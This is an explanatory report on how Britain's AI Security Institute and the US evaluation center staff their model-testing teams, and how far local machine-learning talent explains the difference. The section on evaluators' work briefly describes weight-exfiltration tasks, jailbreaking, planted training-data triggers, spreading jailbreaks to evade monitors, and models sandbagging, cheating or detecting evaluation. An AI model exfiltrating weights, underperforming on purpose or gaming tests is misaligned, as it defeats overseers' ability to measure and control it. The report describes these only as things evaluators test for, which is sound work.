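# Local machine-learning talent and the staffing of government AI evaluation teams

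## What government model evaluators do and where they are recruited

A government AI evaluation team is a group of technical staff who test advanced AI models for a state. They test whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards hold under attack. The most important models to test are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Only a few companies train them, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of the testing takes place before a model's public release (pre-deployment testing) and depends on the developer's consent.

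Britain founded its team in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, it is the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. The US center began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, inside the Department of Commerce. It has been much smaller than AISI. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the US government could call up AI experts in a crisis, puts its staff at slightly over 20. Canada, France and South Korea also have evaluation bodies.

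The British team is the one that grew, even though the leading American developers are in the San Francisco Bay Area and the US center has an office in downtown San Francisco. If team size followed from where machine-learning researchers live, the American team should be larger. How much local talent explains such differences depends on what the job involves and how many people could do it.

### The work

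Evaluators start from a harm and work backwards. AISI's cyber specialists work with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that defends networks, to sketch ways an attacker might use a model and list the abilities the model would need. Their colleagues who study autonomous systems, models that might act outside human control, use fault-tree analysis, a method from the nuclear and aviation industries, to split one large capability into smaller ones and write tasks for each. They wrote 50 tasks for self-replication across the internet. In one, a model has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) while finishing a legitimate job, and a language model acting as judge looks for signs of the theft.

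Evaluation teams also need people to build the mock websites and networks in which the tests run. By the time it published its agenda, AISI had written more than 80 automated tests for cyber attacks alone, the hardest at roughly a professional's level. Hard tests can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of one evaluation company said that a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark would require him to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

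A model often performs below its real ability on the tasks until evaluators draw that ability out, a process they call elicitation. They rewrite prompts, give the model tools (for taking apart compiled programs, for example), wrap it in software that lets it work through many steps, and sometimes train it further. AISI found that automated tests often miss the upper limit of a model's ability even after this work, so it has mixed teams of cyber and AI specialists probe the model by hand and record how little human help it needs to complete a task.

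Evaluators have little time for this work. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does much the same work outside government, had 10 business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and tested it with five tasks. Its evaluators had to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Other testers told Axios in July 2026 that their time with new models had shrunk, in some cases from weeks to days, and that they often shared a single rate-limited connection with other testing groups.

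Attacking safeguards is a separate skill. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what the training misses. Evaluators try to get past both, which they call jailbreaking or, more broadly, red-teaming. A simple version needs no ingenuity. AISI and other parts of the British government wrote a set of requests for help with crime, reworded them many times, gave them to a range of models and had another language model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. This measures only whether a model complies with a single typed request. AISI's 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, describes harder work: software that generates its own attacks, hidden triggers planted in training data, and tests of whether a monitoring system detects an attacker who spreads a jailbreak over many conversations.

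Evaluators then have to interpret the results. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, the task is broken, the evaluators elicited its abilities poorly, or it is underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model may also succeed by cheating. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models now cheat more and increasingly learn when they are being evaluated. Evaluators therefore study the record of what the model did at each step, and AISI plans to compare models' scores with those of human experts. AISI is also trying out statistical models that use information from related tasks to estimate how uncertain a score is when a test yields only a few data points.

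Evaluators must also be able to explain their results in writing and in conversation, for example by telling an official why a score on a hacking test should or should not worry anyone. The US center expects the staff who assess frontier models to write reports, briefings and memos for other parts of government. AISI briefs British ministries, the US government and national security partners, and tells developers about the weaknesses it finds so that they can fix them.

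### The skills, and which of them are scarce

These duties require five kinds of specialist. Research engineers build the test environments and keep thousands of runs reliable. Machine-learning researchers choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions. AISI divides the two roles this way in its advertisement, though people can move between them. Cyber security specialists and biologists know what a real attack or a real laboratory protocol involves. Measurement scientists check whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and the US center specifically seeks them.

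CSET's *AI hiring is hard but that doesn't mean there's a skills gap*, which dates from the Biden administration, reports little evidence of a general shortage of AI workers in the United States. It found that the supply of software developers and data scientists was responding to demand, and that any real shortage was probably confined to very specialised roles such as research scientists. The market has changed a good deal since then, but the distinction still matters because evaluation teams hire these specialists.

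According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR had around 35 employees in 2026 and advertised salaries of up to $503,000, but still could not hire enough researchers. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that the constraint was talent, not money. METR is well funded and based in the Bay Area, so neither a lack of money nor distance from the research community can explain the shortage. An older post, *METR is hiring ML research engineers and scientists*, already described people with substantial experience of machine-learning research and development as the main bottleneck.

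Having worked as an AI researcher helps a great deal in judging whether a model can do that job. The most relevant experience comes from training and attacking very large models, which few organisations outside the developers can afford to do. NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, a chapter of a report by the US telecommunications and information agency, quotes a comment from Anthropic that red-teaming "talent currently resides within private AI labs". Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and the claim is too strong today, when AISI can advertise colleagues who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. But those careers also suggest that many of the best evaluators learned their skills at a developer.

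People with expertise in two fields are even scarcer. Government staff and outside experts told LawAI that individuals with world-class expertise in both AI and another relevant domain are "exceedingly rare". The US government has plenty of cyber specialists, but few also understand AI, and one interviewee described a continuing loss of people who combine AI with biology. Hiring one expert in each field is only a partial substitute, because the two need time to learn to understand each other. LawAI was asking about emergencies, which don't allow that time. A permanent team has longer, though having only ten days to test an unreleased model creates similar time pressure.

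METR has tested whether AI systems could themselves relieve the shortage. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), it asked models to design new evaluations, which its researchers then scored. METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models improve quickly, so this result may not last, but in late 2026 a fairly small number of people still had to decide what was worth testing.

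### Local talent as an explanation

The explanation examined here is that a government can staff an evaluation team if a strong machine-learning research community lives within its borders. A research community here means the researchers and engineers in one city region, whether they work in universities, institutes or companies. If the explanation is right, four things should follow.

1. Larger communities yield larger teams. A ranking of cities by their number of researchers should roughly match a ranking of governments by their number of evaluators.
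2. Staff come mainly from the local city. Their previous employers should be the universities and companies nearby, and a team that had to bring most of its people from abroad would count against the theory.
3. Offices near the community fill their posts more easily than offices elsewhere, even when the employer and the pay are the same.
4. Governments without such a community struggle. They should have long vacancies, very small teams or a heavy dependence on outside contractors.

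A match between community size and team size would prove little by itself, since rich countries tend to have both many researchers and well-funded ministries. Where the staff came from is better evidence, because it traces the route by which talent is supposed to reach the government. A comparison between offices would be better still, and the US center seems well suited to one because it has offices in Washington and San Francisco. But its vacancies can't show how easily each office fills jobs, because the center's careers page listed six teams at the end of September 2026 and none of them was hiring.

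Four factors other than local talent could explain how well a government staffs its evaluation team. A government with enough money can offer salaries and computing power that draw evaluators from anywhere. Senior political backing can exempt a team from ordinary hiring rules and protect it from budget cuts. Strong security agencies already employ experts in cyber attack and weapons science, and can lend them to a new team along with secret knowledge of real threats. Access to developers also attracts applicants, because good researchers want to work on models that nobody outside the companies has seen.

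AISI's advertisement appeals to all four. AISI promises the best-funded team in the field, direct lines to the prime minister's office, work alongside national security experts and access to several models before their release. The advertisement does not mention London's research community, and AISI lets some staff work from government offices in other cities, such as Edinburgh and Bristol. The advertisement shows what AISI believes will persuade people, but the omission of London's research community may mean little, since advertisements are meant to promote the employer and researchers who already live in London know the city.

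### The recruiting pool

The number of researchers in a city is a poor guide to the number a government could hire. What counts is the recruiting pool, the part of the community that has the right skills, may legally take the job and would accept it. As a product:

recruiting pool = researchers × share with the skills × share eligible × share willing

Each share is a fraction of the people left after the previous step, so "share willing" means the fraction of skilled, eligible people who are willing to join. Eligibility depends on nationality rules, security clearance and financial interests in the companies under test. AISI can take applicants of any nationality, while the US center requires citizenship. Willingness depends on pay and the employer's reputation. Several researchers at frontier developers told LawAI that they would be less likely to join a programme under the US Department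 of Homeland Security, because of its bureaucracy and because they objected to some of its work.

A city with fewer researchers can supply more government evaluators, as a hypothetical example shows. City A has 20,000 researchers and city B has 4,000, and 5% in each have the skills to evaluate models. City A's government can hire 40% of its skilled researchers, and 5% of those would accept, which gives it 20 recruits. City B's government can hire 90%, and 20% of those would accept, which gives it 36.

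City A: 20,000 × 5% × 40% × 5% = 20 recruits

City B: 4,000 × 5% × 90% × 20% = 36 recruits

City A has 1,000 skilled researchers and city B has 200, but city B has more potential recruits, 36 compared with 20. Only 2% of city A's researchers are both eligible and willing (40% × 5%), compared with 18% in city B (90% × 20%). To match city B through size alone, city A would need 1,800 researchers, an increase no government can arrange in a few years. It could also reach 36 recruits by raising willingness from 5% to 9%, or by opening the posts to 72% of its skilled researchers instead of 40%. A better offer or a change in the hiring rules might achieve either.

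The terms of the product also depend on one another. A large developer in the city probably raises the share of people with the skills, because people learn them on the job there, and lowers the share willing to leave for a government salary. The government's recruiting pool could therefore shrink after a famous laboratory opens in the city. The formula counts only people who already live there, but researchers move. If a team fills its posts with people who moved from other countries, the local pool did not limit its size.

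The formula treats all 36 recruits as interchangeable, which is implausible given the shortage of experienced researchers. A fully staffed team can still produce little of value if nobody on it can decide which tests are worth building and recognise a misleading result. Senior people also make further hiring possible. LawAI found that government hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to assess specialists quickly, so an early recruit who can tell a strong candidate from a weak one saves a team from expensive mistakes. AISI's advertisement names the two researchers who lead its misuse team, presumably because applicants will know their work. If the arrival of one respected researcher in city A raised willingness from 5% to 9%, the pool would grow by 16 people, as many as 16,000 extra residents would add at the old rate.

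Evaluation teams are small compared with the research communities around them. METR, for example, has a few dozen people. A government that wants a team of that size needs a research community with some hundreds of skilled people, and it must offer terms that a fair number of them can and will accept. Local talent may therefore act as a threshold. A government below it would struggle to staff a team, as in the fourth prediction, but above it the number of researchers could double without increasing the number of evaluators.

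## How large the six cities' machine-learning communities are

The United States has far more machine-learning researchers than Britain, South Korea, Canada or France, however they are counted. Britain and South Korea come next, with similar numbers on most measures, followed by Canada and France. This ranking compares countries because the figures that cover all five are national, while figures for individual cities come from sources that count different things. National totals are still useful for judging staffing, since a government can recruit from anywhere in the country.

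### National figures

The first author of a paper has usually done most of the work, so counting first authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, is a fair way to locate active researchers. The Economist counted them for the 2025 conference by where they work, and MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces the results. There were 1,810 in the United States, 244 in South Korea, 230 in the United Kingdom, 140 in Canada and 103 in France. The United States had almost eight times as many as the United Kingdom.

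The countries rank in the same order in the wider academic literature, but the gaps are smaller. According to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), the United States produced 12.01% of the world's AI publications in 2025, compared with 2.99% for South Korea, 2.74% for Britain, and just under 1.7% each for Canada and France. Of the five, only South Korea has increased its share since 2000, from 1.80%. Britain's share fell from 8.03% and Canada's from 3.32%. A falling share does not necessarily mean fewer researchers, because output has grown so much elsewhere, above all in China and India.

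South Korea does less well on highly cited work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 and credits each country once for every paper with an author there. The United States has 46, Britain nine and Canada five, and neither South Korea nor France is among the ten places in the chart. With counts this small, a few papers can move a country several ranks, so the list is weak evidence about any country except the United States and China.

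### City figures

The best recent figure for San Francisco is 3.34 AI researchers and engineers per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with 2.81 in Seattle and 2.46 in Amsterdam. Including software developers, data scientists and people in less technical AI jobs raises San Francisco's figure to 23.86 per 1,000. These figures come from *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) by Interface, a European think tank, which analysed public professional profiles that the company Revelio Labs had gathered by September 2025.

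A rough ceiling on the headcount follows from another of Interface's numbers. Bengaluru has just over 207,000 AI professionals of all kinds, more than double the number in any American city. San Francisco must therefore have fewer than about 103,500, of whom 14% are researchers and engineers:

207,000 ÷ 2 × (3.34 ÷ 23.86) ≈ 14,500 people

Interface's San Francisco figure may miss a large part of the Bay Area's machine-learning community. If Interface used the official San Francisco metropolitan area, the figure excludes San Jose, Palo Alto and Mountain View, and with them Stanford University and Google's headquarters.

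The evidence on Paris conflicts. Interface places Munich, Amsterdam and Berlin among the 25 metropolitan areas with the most AI professionals but leaves Paris out, which implies that Paris has fewer than Berlin. Yet AI World's *The EU AI ecosystem 2023–2025* (2026) ranks Paris first among EU cities in research output, with a count of 891 for 2025, against 290 for Madrid and 277 for Munich. Strict data protection norms, which Interface warns can reduce the number of public profiles, are a poor explanation for a gap between Paris and Berlin, because Germany has strict norms too. Paris may have many people who publish and fewer who describe themselves as AI engineers. For evaluation work, AI World's count is probably the better guide to the supply of researchers, and Interface's to the supply of engineers.

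Montreal and Toronto each have a national AI institute, Mila and the Vector Institute respectively. *Canadian research on full display at NeurIPS 2024 conference* (2024), published by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that runs the country's programme of funded AI professorships, reports 98 accepted papers for Vector and over 60 for Mila. CIFAR (2023) had reported 96 for Mila at the previous year's conference. Montreal's community is very unlikely to have shrunk by a third in a year, so these counts are too unstable to show which city's is larger. Vector's total also includes people who live elsewhere, such as Jeff Clune, a Vector faculty member who is a professor at the University of British Columbia, on the other side of the country.

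*Which Markets Have the Most Tech Talent*, by the property company CBRE, counts workers instead of papers. Toronto, Montreal and Vancouver together have 60% of Canada's AI specialists, while the Bay Area, New York, Seattle and Washington, the four largest American markets, have 37% of the American total. The Bay Area is the largest of the four, so its share must be between 9% and 37%. If NeurIPS first authors were distributed the same way, the Bay Area would have between about 170 and 670 of them, compared with 230 in all of Britain. Researchers may well be distributed differently from AI specialists in general, but the American lead remains when one looks at a single region. The US center can also recruit in Washington.

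The machine-learning communities in London and Seoul are the hardest to measure. *Revisiting the 2025 GII Ranking of World's Top 100 Innovation Clusters*, from the UN's intellectual property agency (WIPO), ranks the San Francisco and San Jose area third, Seoul fifth and London eighth, based on patents, scientific publications and venture capital deals. Seoul has 5.4% of the world's international patent applications, presumably in large part because of electronics, and London has 4% of venture capital deals. Both are clearly large technology centres, but the ranking covers every kind of technology, so it can't be used to establish how many machine-learning researchers either has.

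| City | City figure | First authors at NeurIPS 2025, whole country, from MUFG | Share of world AI publications in 2025, whole country, from *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis* | Papers among the 100 most cited of 2024, whole country, from Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 3.34 AI researchers and engineers per 1,000 people in San Francisco, September 2025, from Interface | 1,810 | 12.01% | 46 |
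| London | Not established | 230 | 2.74% | 9 |
| Seoul | Not established | 244 | 2.99% | Not charted |
| Toronto | 98 Vector Institute papers at NeurIPS 2024, from CIFAR | 140 | 1.67% | 5 |
| Montreal | Over 60 Mila papers at NeurIPS 2024, from CIFAR | 140 | 1.67% | 5 |
| Paris | Research output of 891 in 2025, from AI World | 103 | 1.66% | Not charted |

The local-talent theory's first prediction is that larger communities yield larger teams. These figures count against it, since the American team is much smaller than the British one. The theory also implies that South Korea's team should be about as large as Britain's.

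### What the counts include and leave out

Paper counts favour universities because developers keep much of their most valuable work secret. A research engineer who has spent three years keeping large training runs stable may have no recent first-author paper, yet would be a strong recruit for an evaluation team. A doctoral student who proves theorems about small networks would appear in every count but might need a year of training before they could test a frontier model.

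Profile data capture more engineers, but they rely on a loose definition. Interface's category of AI researchers and engineers includes anyone whose job involves developing, applying or researching deep learning. Someone who adapts an image classifier for a supermarket would qualify. Interface used a language model to classify the profiles, and it was right on 80% of a test set of 100 that people had classified by hand. The errors should partly cancel out in a large city, but a count of a few thousand people could still be far from the true number.

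LinkedIn data have a similar weakness, because members describe their own skills. In *LinkedIn data*, the OECD's AI observatory defines a measure based on these descriptions as the share of an occupation's 50 most typical skills that are AI skills. If four of an engineer's 50 typical skills are AI skills, the score is 8%. This measures how common AI skills are in a job but gives little indication of how advanced they are. LatestLY's *Hiring Surge in India* reports that, by LinkedIn's own count, AI engineers make up 3.0% of its members in both San Francisco and Bengaluru, but this is weak evidence that the two cities have equal experience with frontier models.

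National totals can also mislead about a particular city. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of NeurIPS 2025, singles out KAIST as South Korea's notable institution, but KAIST's main campus is in Daejeon, well to the south of Seoul. The analysis also found that many leading authors hold university and company posts at the same time. A tally of affiliations can therefore count the same person twice, and it is hard to tell which employer a government would have to negotiate with. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* deals with this by using the affiliation in the author's email address. MacroPolo also records the country where a researcher works separately from the country where the employer is headquartered, which matters for London because many researchers there work for American companies.

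These figures all count people by where they work, not by nationality, so they don't show the effect of the US center's citizenship rule. Interface reports that 67% of the top AI researchers at American institutions come from abroad. Some have since become citizens, so the rule must exclude a smaller share than that, but it could still roughly halve the American recruiting pool. The rule alone could not cancel an eightfold lead in first authors, so willingness to take government posts, or the supply of them, must explain much of the rest.

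### Canada's claim to the third-highest-impact cluster

CIFAR makes a much stronger claim for Canada than the table suggests. It funds 143 professors, known as Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, and CIFAR (2026) describes them as collectively "the third-highest impact AI research cluster in the world". The Canadian government repeats the claim, but it can be traced only to CIFAR. Elissa Strome, who directs the national AI strategy there, attributed the ranking to "the data that we have at CIFAR", according to BetaKit. BetaKit's account of the announcement doesn't mention an outside assessor, define impact or list the clusters that came first, second or fourth. CIFAR also had an interest in a high ranking, because it had asked the government the previous summer to extend the programme.

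The Stanford list partly tests the claim. If impact means recent highly cited papers, the claim looks doubtful, because Canada as a whole had five of the top 100 in 2024 and came ninth of the ten places charted. Dividing the United States and China into cities would only add competitors. Citations over a whole career might support the claim better, as the chairs include Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) whose influential work goes back decades. Citations per person would favour the claim even more, but this would be a result of selection, since a programme that picks 143 leading professors should score well on average against cities or universities that include everyone.

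The chairs work at universities across Canada, so they are also not a cluster in the ordinary sense. *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that three-quarters of the 42 positions announced in May 2026 belong to the institute in Edmonton, some 2,700 kilometres from Toronto. The ranking may be true on some definition, but until CIFAR publishes that definition, the ranking is not evidence of how many evaluators Montreal or Toronto could supply.

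### Where the researchers work

In San Francisco, 61% of technology workers are employed directly by high-tech companies, according to CBRE figures in Fortune (2026). In Toronto, financial firms have one of North America's highest concentrations of AI specialists, at 19%, just behind New York and Dallas at 20%. These figures cover technology workers in general, but they suggest that a government often has to outbid a developer or another technology company in the Bay Area, and may have to outbid a bank in Toronto.

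Stanford HAI found that companies produced about a quarter of American AI publications in 2024, compared with 11.5% worldwide. Because companies publish only some of their research, their share of all AI research must be higher.

Canada's best-known researchers mostly hold university posts. This is an advantage because a university department usually stays in a city, while a foreign developer can shut a branch quickly. Google DeepMind closed its Edmonton laboratory, which Sutton led with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, but Hemmadi reports that all three have had their chairs at the University of Alberta renewed. Professors are also easier for a government evaluation team to borrow than a developer's employees are.

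London depends much more on a single American-owned employer, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. *A Talented Home for AI*, an undated survey of European engineers by the investor Sequoia Capital, names DeepMind as a significant employer of AI talent. Paris has a more varied mix of employers, with dozens of AI laboratories and hundreds of start-ups, according to Interface. None of these sources breaks down the researchers in London, Paris or Seoul by type of employer, so any claim about the exact balance would be a guess.

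### Migration

The United States still has more AI researchers than any other country, but far fewer are moving there than before. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. According to Interface, the share of American workers who changed jobs and went abroad grew from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025, and more AI workers now move from the United States to Europe than the other way. The United States still has the largest net inflow of the 19 countries Stanford HAI follows, which is possible because it can lose people to Europe while gaining more from India and elsewhere.

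Canada has gone from gaining people to losing them. ETV Bharat (2026), reporting on the same Stanford index, gives Canada a net flow of −7.1 in 2025, after strong inflows around 2020, compared with −2.4 for Germany and −16.9 for India. It gives no unit, so the figures show only the direction of each flow and how the countries rank. Interface found that France is still the largest net European destination for American technology workers, but movement both ways has slowed, and French visas for salaried workers fell by 15.9% in 2025. It remains unclear whether London and Seoul are gaining or losing people.

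Fewer foreign arrivals make little immediate difference to the US center, which could not have hired most of them. But the same change may enlarge the British pool, because AISI can recruit people who leave the United States, whether they are British, American or Indian.

### How many people have the right experience

None of these datasets shows how many people have trained, attacked or evaluated frontier models. As a rough illustration, if 1% to 5% of the people Interface classes as AI researchers and engineers have this experience, San Francisco, with at most 14,500 researchers and engineers, would have at most 145 to 725 such people. Berlin, with 2,850, would have about 30 to 140. Interface puts Germany at over 17,000 and Britain higher still, so Britain as a whole would have at least 170 to 850.

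The true share surely differs by city. It should be highest in the Bay Area, where OpenAI and Anthropic train their models, and high in London because of Google DeepMind. In a city without a frontier developer, it could be well under 1%. Safety research adds some people whom developers do not employ, probably dozens in any one city rather than thousands. One example is David Duvenaud at the University of Toronto, whose work on AI safety Hemmadi mentions.

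At the bottom of the range, a community the size of Berlin's would contain fewer suitable people than METR employs, and its government would have to persuade all of them to join or recruit elsewhere. At the top, a quarter of the suitable people could fill a team of METR's size. San Francisco could fill such a team even at 1%, if a quarter of its suitable people were eligible and willing. A shortage of local talent could therefore hold back a government that relies on a community of a few thousand, but it is a much less likely explanation for the American team's small size.

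## London: the UK AI Security Institute

In June 2023 Britain's technology department employed one AI researcher. By the middle of 2026 AISI, which grew out of a taskforce in that department, had more than 100 technical staff. London already had a large research community in 2023, and Google DeepMind had its headquarters there, so the community's size can't explain either the initial shortage of government researchers or the rapid growth that followed. The government changed what it offered researchers by creating research posts, paying well above ordinary civil service rates, accepting applicants of almost any nationality and obtaining models from developers before their release. London's research community still helped, because some of the experienced people AISI wanted already worked in or near the city.

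### Headcount from 2023 to 2026

The lone researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the technology secretary on AI policy, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the Frontier AI Taskforce that month, with the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. Sometime before the taskforce became AISI in November, a minister told Parliament that it had 14 researchers, according to Parallel Parliament's copy of the answer.

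Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported 23 technical researchers on 5 February 2024 and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of that year. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*, from the same month, gives the department's count as 24 and its aim as triple that, or 72. One new hire could explain the difference between the counts, but the targets also differ. AISI doesn't appear to have published a figure for the end of 2024, so it is unclear whether it met either target.

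Figures for AISI's size in 2026 seem to conflict. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from May, gives roughly 100 employees. A month later, the AI Security Institute's *About* page put its technical staff alone at over 100 and also mentioned policy, operations and strategy teams. In September the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, hired the AISI strategist Fernández Ashman as its chief executive. She wrote in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (2026) that AISI had grown "from dozens to hundreds of staff" during her two years there.

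The New York Times most likely mistook the number of technical staff for the total. If so, AISI had just over 100 technical staff in mid-2026 and perhaps 200 or more staff overall. The overall figure is less certain because it is based on the imprecise word "hundreds" in an announcement about a new chief executive.

| Date | Number | People counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | AI researchers in the technology department | AI Security Institute |
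| Between June and November 2023 | 14 | Taskforce researchers | Parallel Parliament |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers | Hogarth |
| 20 May 2024 | Over 30 | Technical researchers | AI Security Institute |
| May 2026 | Roughly 100 | Employees | The Star |
| June 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff | AI Security Institute |
| September 2026 | "Hundreds" | All staff | Fernández Ashman |

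The number of technical staff is the better figure for comparing governments, because a count of everyone who works on AI policy can be many times larger. *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer from February 2024 (Bhatti, 2024), gave a combined total of roughly 200 officials for the AI policy directorate and AISI. AISI had 23 or 24 researchers at the time, about 12% of that total.

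Even the figure for technical staff may be too low, because AISI is slow to update its website. In March 2026 the site still listed "over 30 technical staff", a number that was almost two years old.

AISI has grown steadily. It added 22 researchers in the eight months to February 2024 and about 70 technical staff in the 25 months from May 2024 to June 2026, a net gain of a little under three a month in both periods. Three people a month is a small loss for a large research community, so London's size probably did not limit growth. The time needed to approve, interview and vet each recruit is more likely to have done so.

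Hogarth also reported that the team's combined experience in frontier AI had risen from 150 years in November 2023 to 168 in January 2024, an average of about seven years for each of its 23 researchers. He did not define the measure, and a few veterans could account for much of the total. He left it out of his next report, so the figures don't show whether the average held up as the team grew.

### Where the staff came from

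AISI does not seem to publish the previous employers, home cities or nationalities of its staff. The New York Times describes them as coming from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, but does not give the number from each. Public profiles of eight people who have led AISI or one of its technical teams give more detail.

Geoffrey Irving, who became research director in 2024 and later chief scientist, had worked at AI developers the longest. His biography on the website of LawZero, a Canadian AI safety nonprofit, lists a doctorate from Stanford and posts at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. Adam Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence and cyber agency. He had worked in government since 2007, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

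Henry de Zoete replaced him in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI and helped set up AISI. He later held a post at an Oxford research group on AI governance, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Nate Burnikell, a career civil servant, has been at AISI since it was a taskforce and ran its technical research and evaluation teams before he became chief strategy officer, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

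| Person | Role at AISI | Last main employer or university before AISI | Its location | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Google DeepMind | London | Hogarth |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | University of Oxford | Oxford | Hogarth |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | University of Oxford | Oxford | Hogarth |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | OpenAI | San Francisco | AI Security Institute |
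| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | GCHQ | Cheltenham | Transformer |
| Henry de Zoete | Director | University of Oxford | Oxford | Oxford Martin School |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer | British civil service | London | *Nate Burnikell* |
| Xander Davies | Joint leader of the misuse red team | Harvard University | Cambridge, Massachusetts | The Star |

The locations are the organisations' headquarters or main sites, so a person may have worked elsewhere. Eric Winsor leads the misuse red team with Davies, but his previous employer is not established.

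Six of the eight came from British organisations or the British state, but only Irving came from a company or university in London. The local-talent theory's second prediction, that staff come mainly from the local city, fails for this group if "local" means London. It does better if "local" includes Oxford, which is about an hour away by train. A professor there can take a job in London without moving, and AISI's catchment area is probably more like the south-east of England than a single city. However, eight prominent people are a poor sample of more than 100, and several were hired to run an organisation rather than to test models.

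Davies is not domestic talent by any definition. He is a 25-year-old American who studied computer science at Harvard and chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. As a US citizen, he could in principle have done the same work at the US center, so by hiring him, AISI removed him from the American recruiting pool.

Whether Irving counts as domestic talent depends on whether the term refers to workplace or training. DeepMind, his last employer, had its headquarters in London, but he trained in California and worked for two American AI developers before joining it. His official biographies don't give his nationality, nor do those of Summerfield, Gal and Leung. Workplace matters most for recruitment, because someone who already lives in London does not have to move, and a government that accepts foreigners can hire the people whom a local developer has brought to the city.

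The size of the British pool also suggests that AISI recruited abroad or trained people itself. By the rough estimate given earlier, at least 170 to 850 people in Britain have trained, attacked or evaluated frontier models. A team of 100 such people would be 59% of the lower number or 12% of the higher one. Few employers could recruit 59% of a country's qualified people, and AISI pays less than its competitors. Some of AISI's technical staff are engineers or cyber specialists who didn't need that experience when they joined, which weakens the comparison.

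### The San Francisco office

AISI also tried to recruit directly in the Bay Area, announcing a San Francisco office on 20 May 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* gave its purposes as hiring more top talent, working closely with the US center and meeting more of the research community. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco* reported that the office would open that summer with a team of technical staff under a research director. AISI promised to advertise the posts soon.

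AISI's later public accounts of itself don't mention the office. *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung's November 2024 review of AISI's work, leaves it out. In late November 2026, AISI's *Careers* page listed desks in London and six other British cities, but none abroad. AISI may have abandoned the plan, or it may have opened a small office and closed it again, but it doesn't seem to have announced either.

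Advertising similar AISI jobs in London and San Francisco at the same time would have helped test the local-talent theory's third prediction, the one about offices. The outcome can't settle the matter, because nobody outside AISI knows whether it advertised the San Francisco posts and failed to fill them or never advertised them. Pay may have been a problem, since AISI's ordinary maximum salary is worth about $195,000, less than half of METR's top advertised salary.

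AISI's technical staff still more than tripled after the announcement, so AISI evidently did not need a permanent base beside the world's largest concentration of machine-learning researchers to grow. At least one American, Davies, was willing to come to London instead.

### Pay and budget

In October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce described persuading leading researchers to join the government as the hardest challenge it had faced. Companies' pay had risen sharply, and the best-known ones also offered prestige and a chance to learn. The taskforce said it could not match their pay and would compete for researchers through its mission.

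AISI has since found a way to pay technical staff more than the civil service normally would. It divides each technical salary into a base salary, which follows civil service grades, and a "technical talent allowance", which the employee receives as ordinary pay. In its September 2026 advertisement, AISI offered its most junior recruits £65,000 to £75,000, of which £39,850 was base salary. At the top level it offered £145,000, made up of a £74,605 base and a £70,395 allowance. The two highest levels have the same base, so a researcher promoted from one to the other gets the whole increase through the allowance.

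The maximum of £145,000 applies to everyone below the senior leaders. The New York Times reports that many staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. It names no individuals or amounts, but such a pay gap is plausible given what developers pay experienced researchers. AISI's pension contribution, 28.97% of base salary, adds £21,613 at the top level, which does little to close the gap.

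The same scale is more attractive to people at the start of their careers, since £65,000 is well above what most British universities pay a researcher who has just finished a doctorate. AISI should therefore find it easier to attract young researchers and academics than people with five or ten years at a developer. It also gives some of its young staff a lot of responsibility, such as Davies, who leads a team at 25. Hiring young people does more to increase staff numbers than to ease the shortage of experienced people. To recruit experienced staff, AISI has to rely on its mission and on the few who can afford a pay cut.

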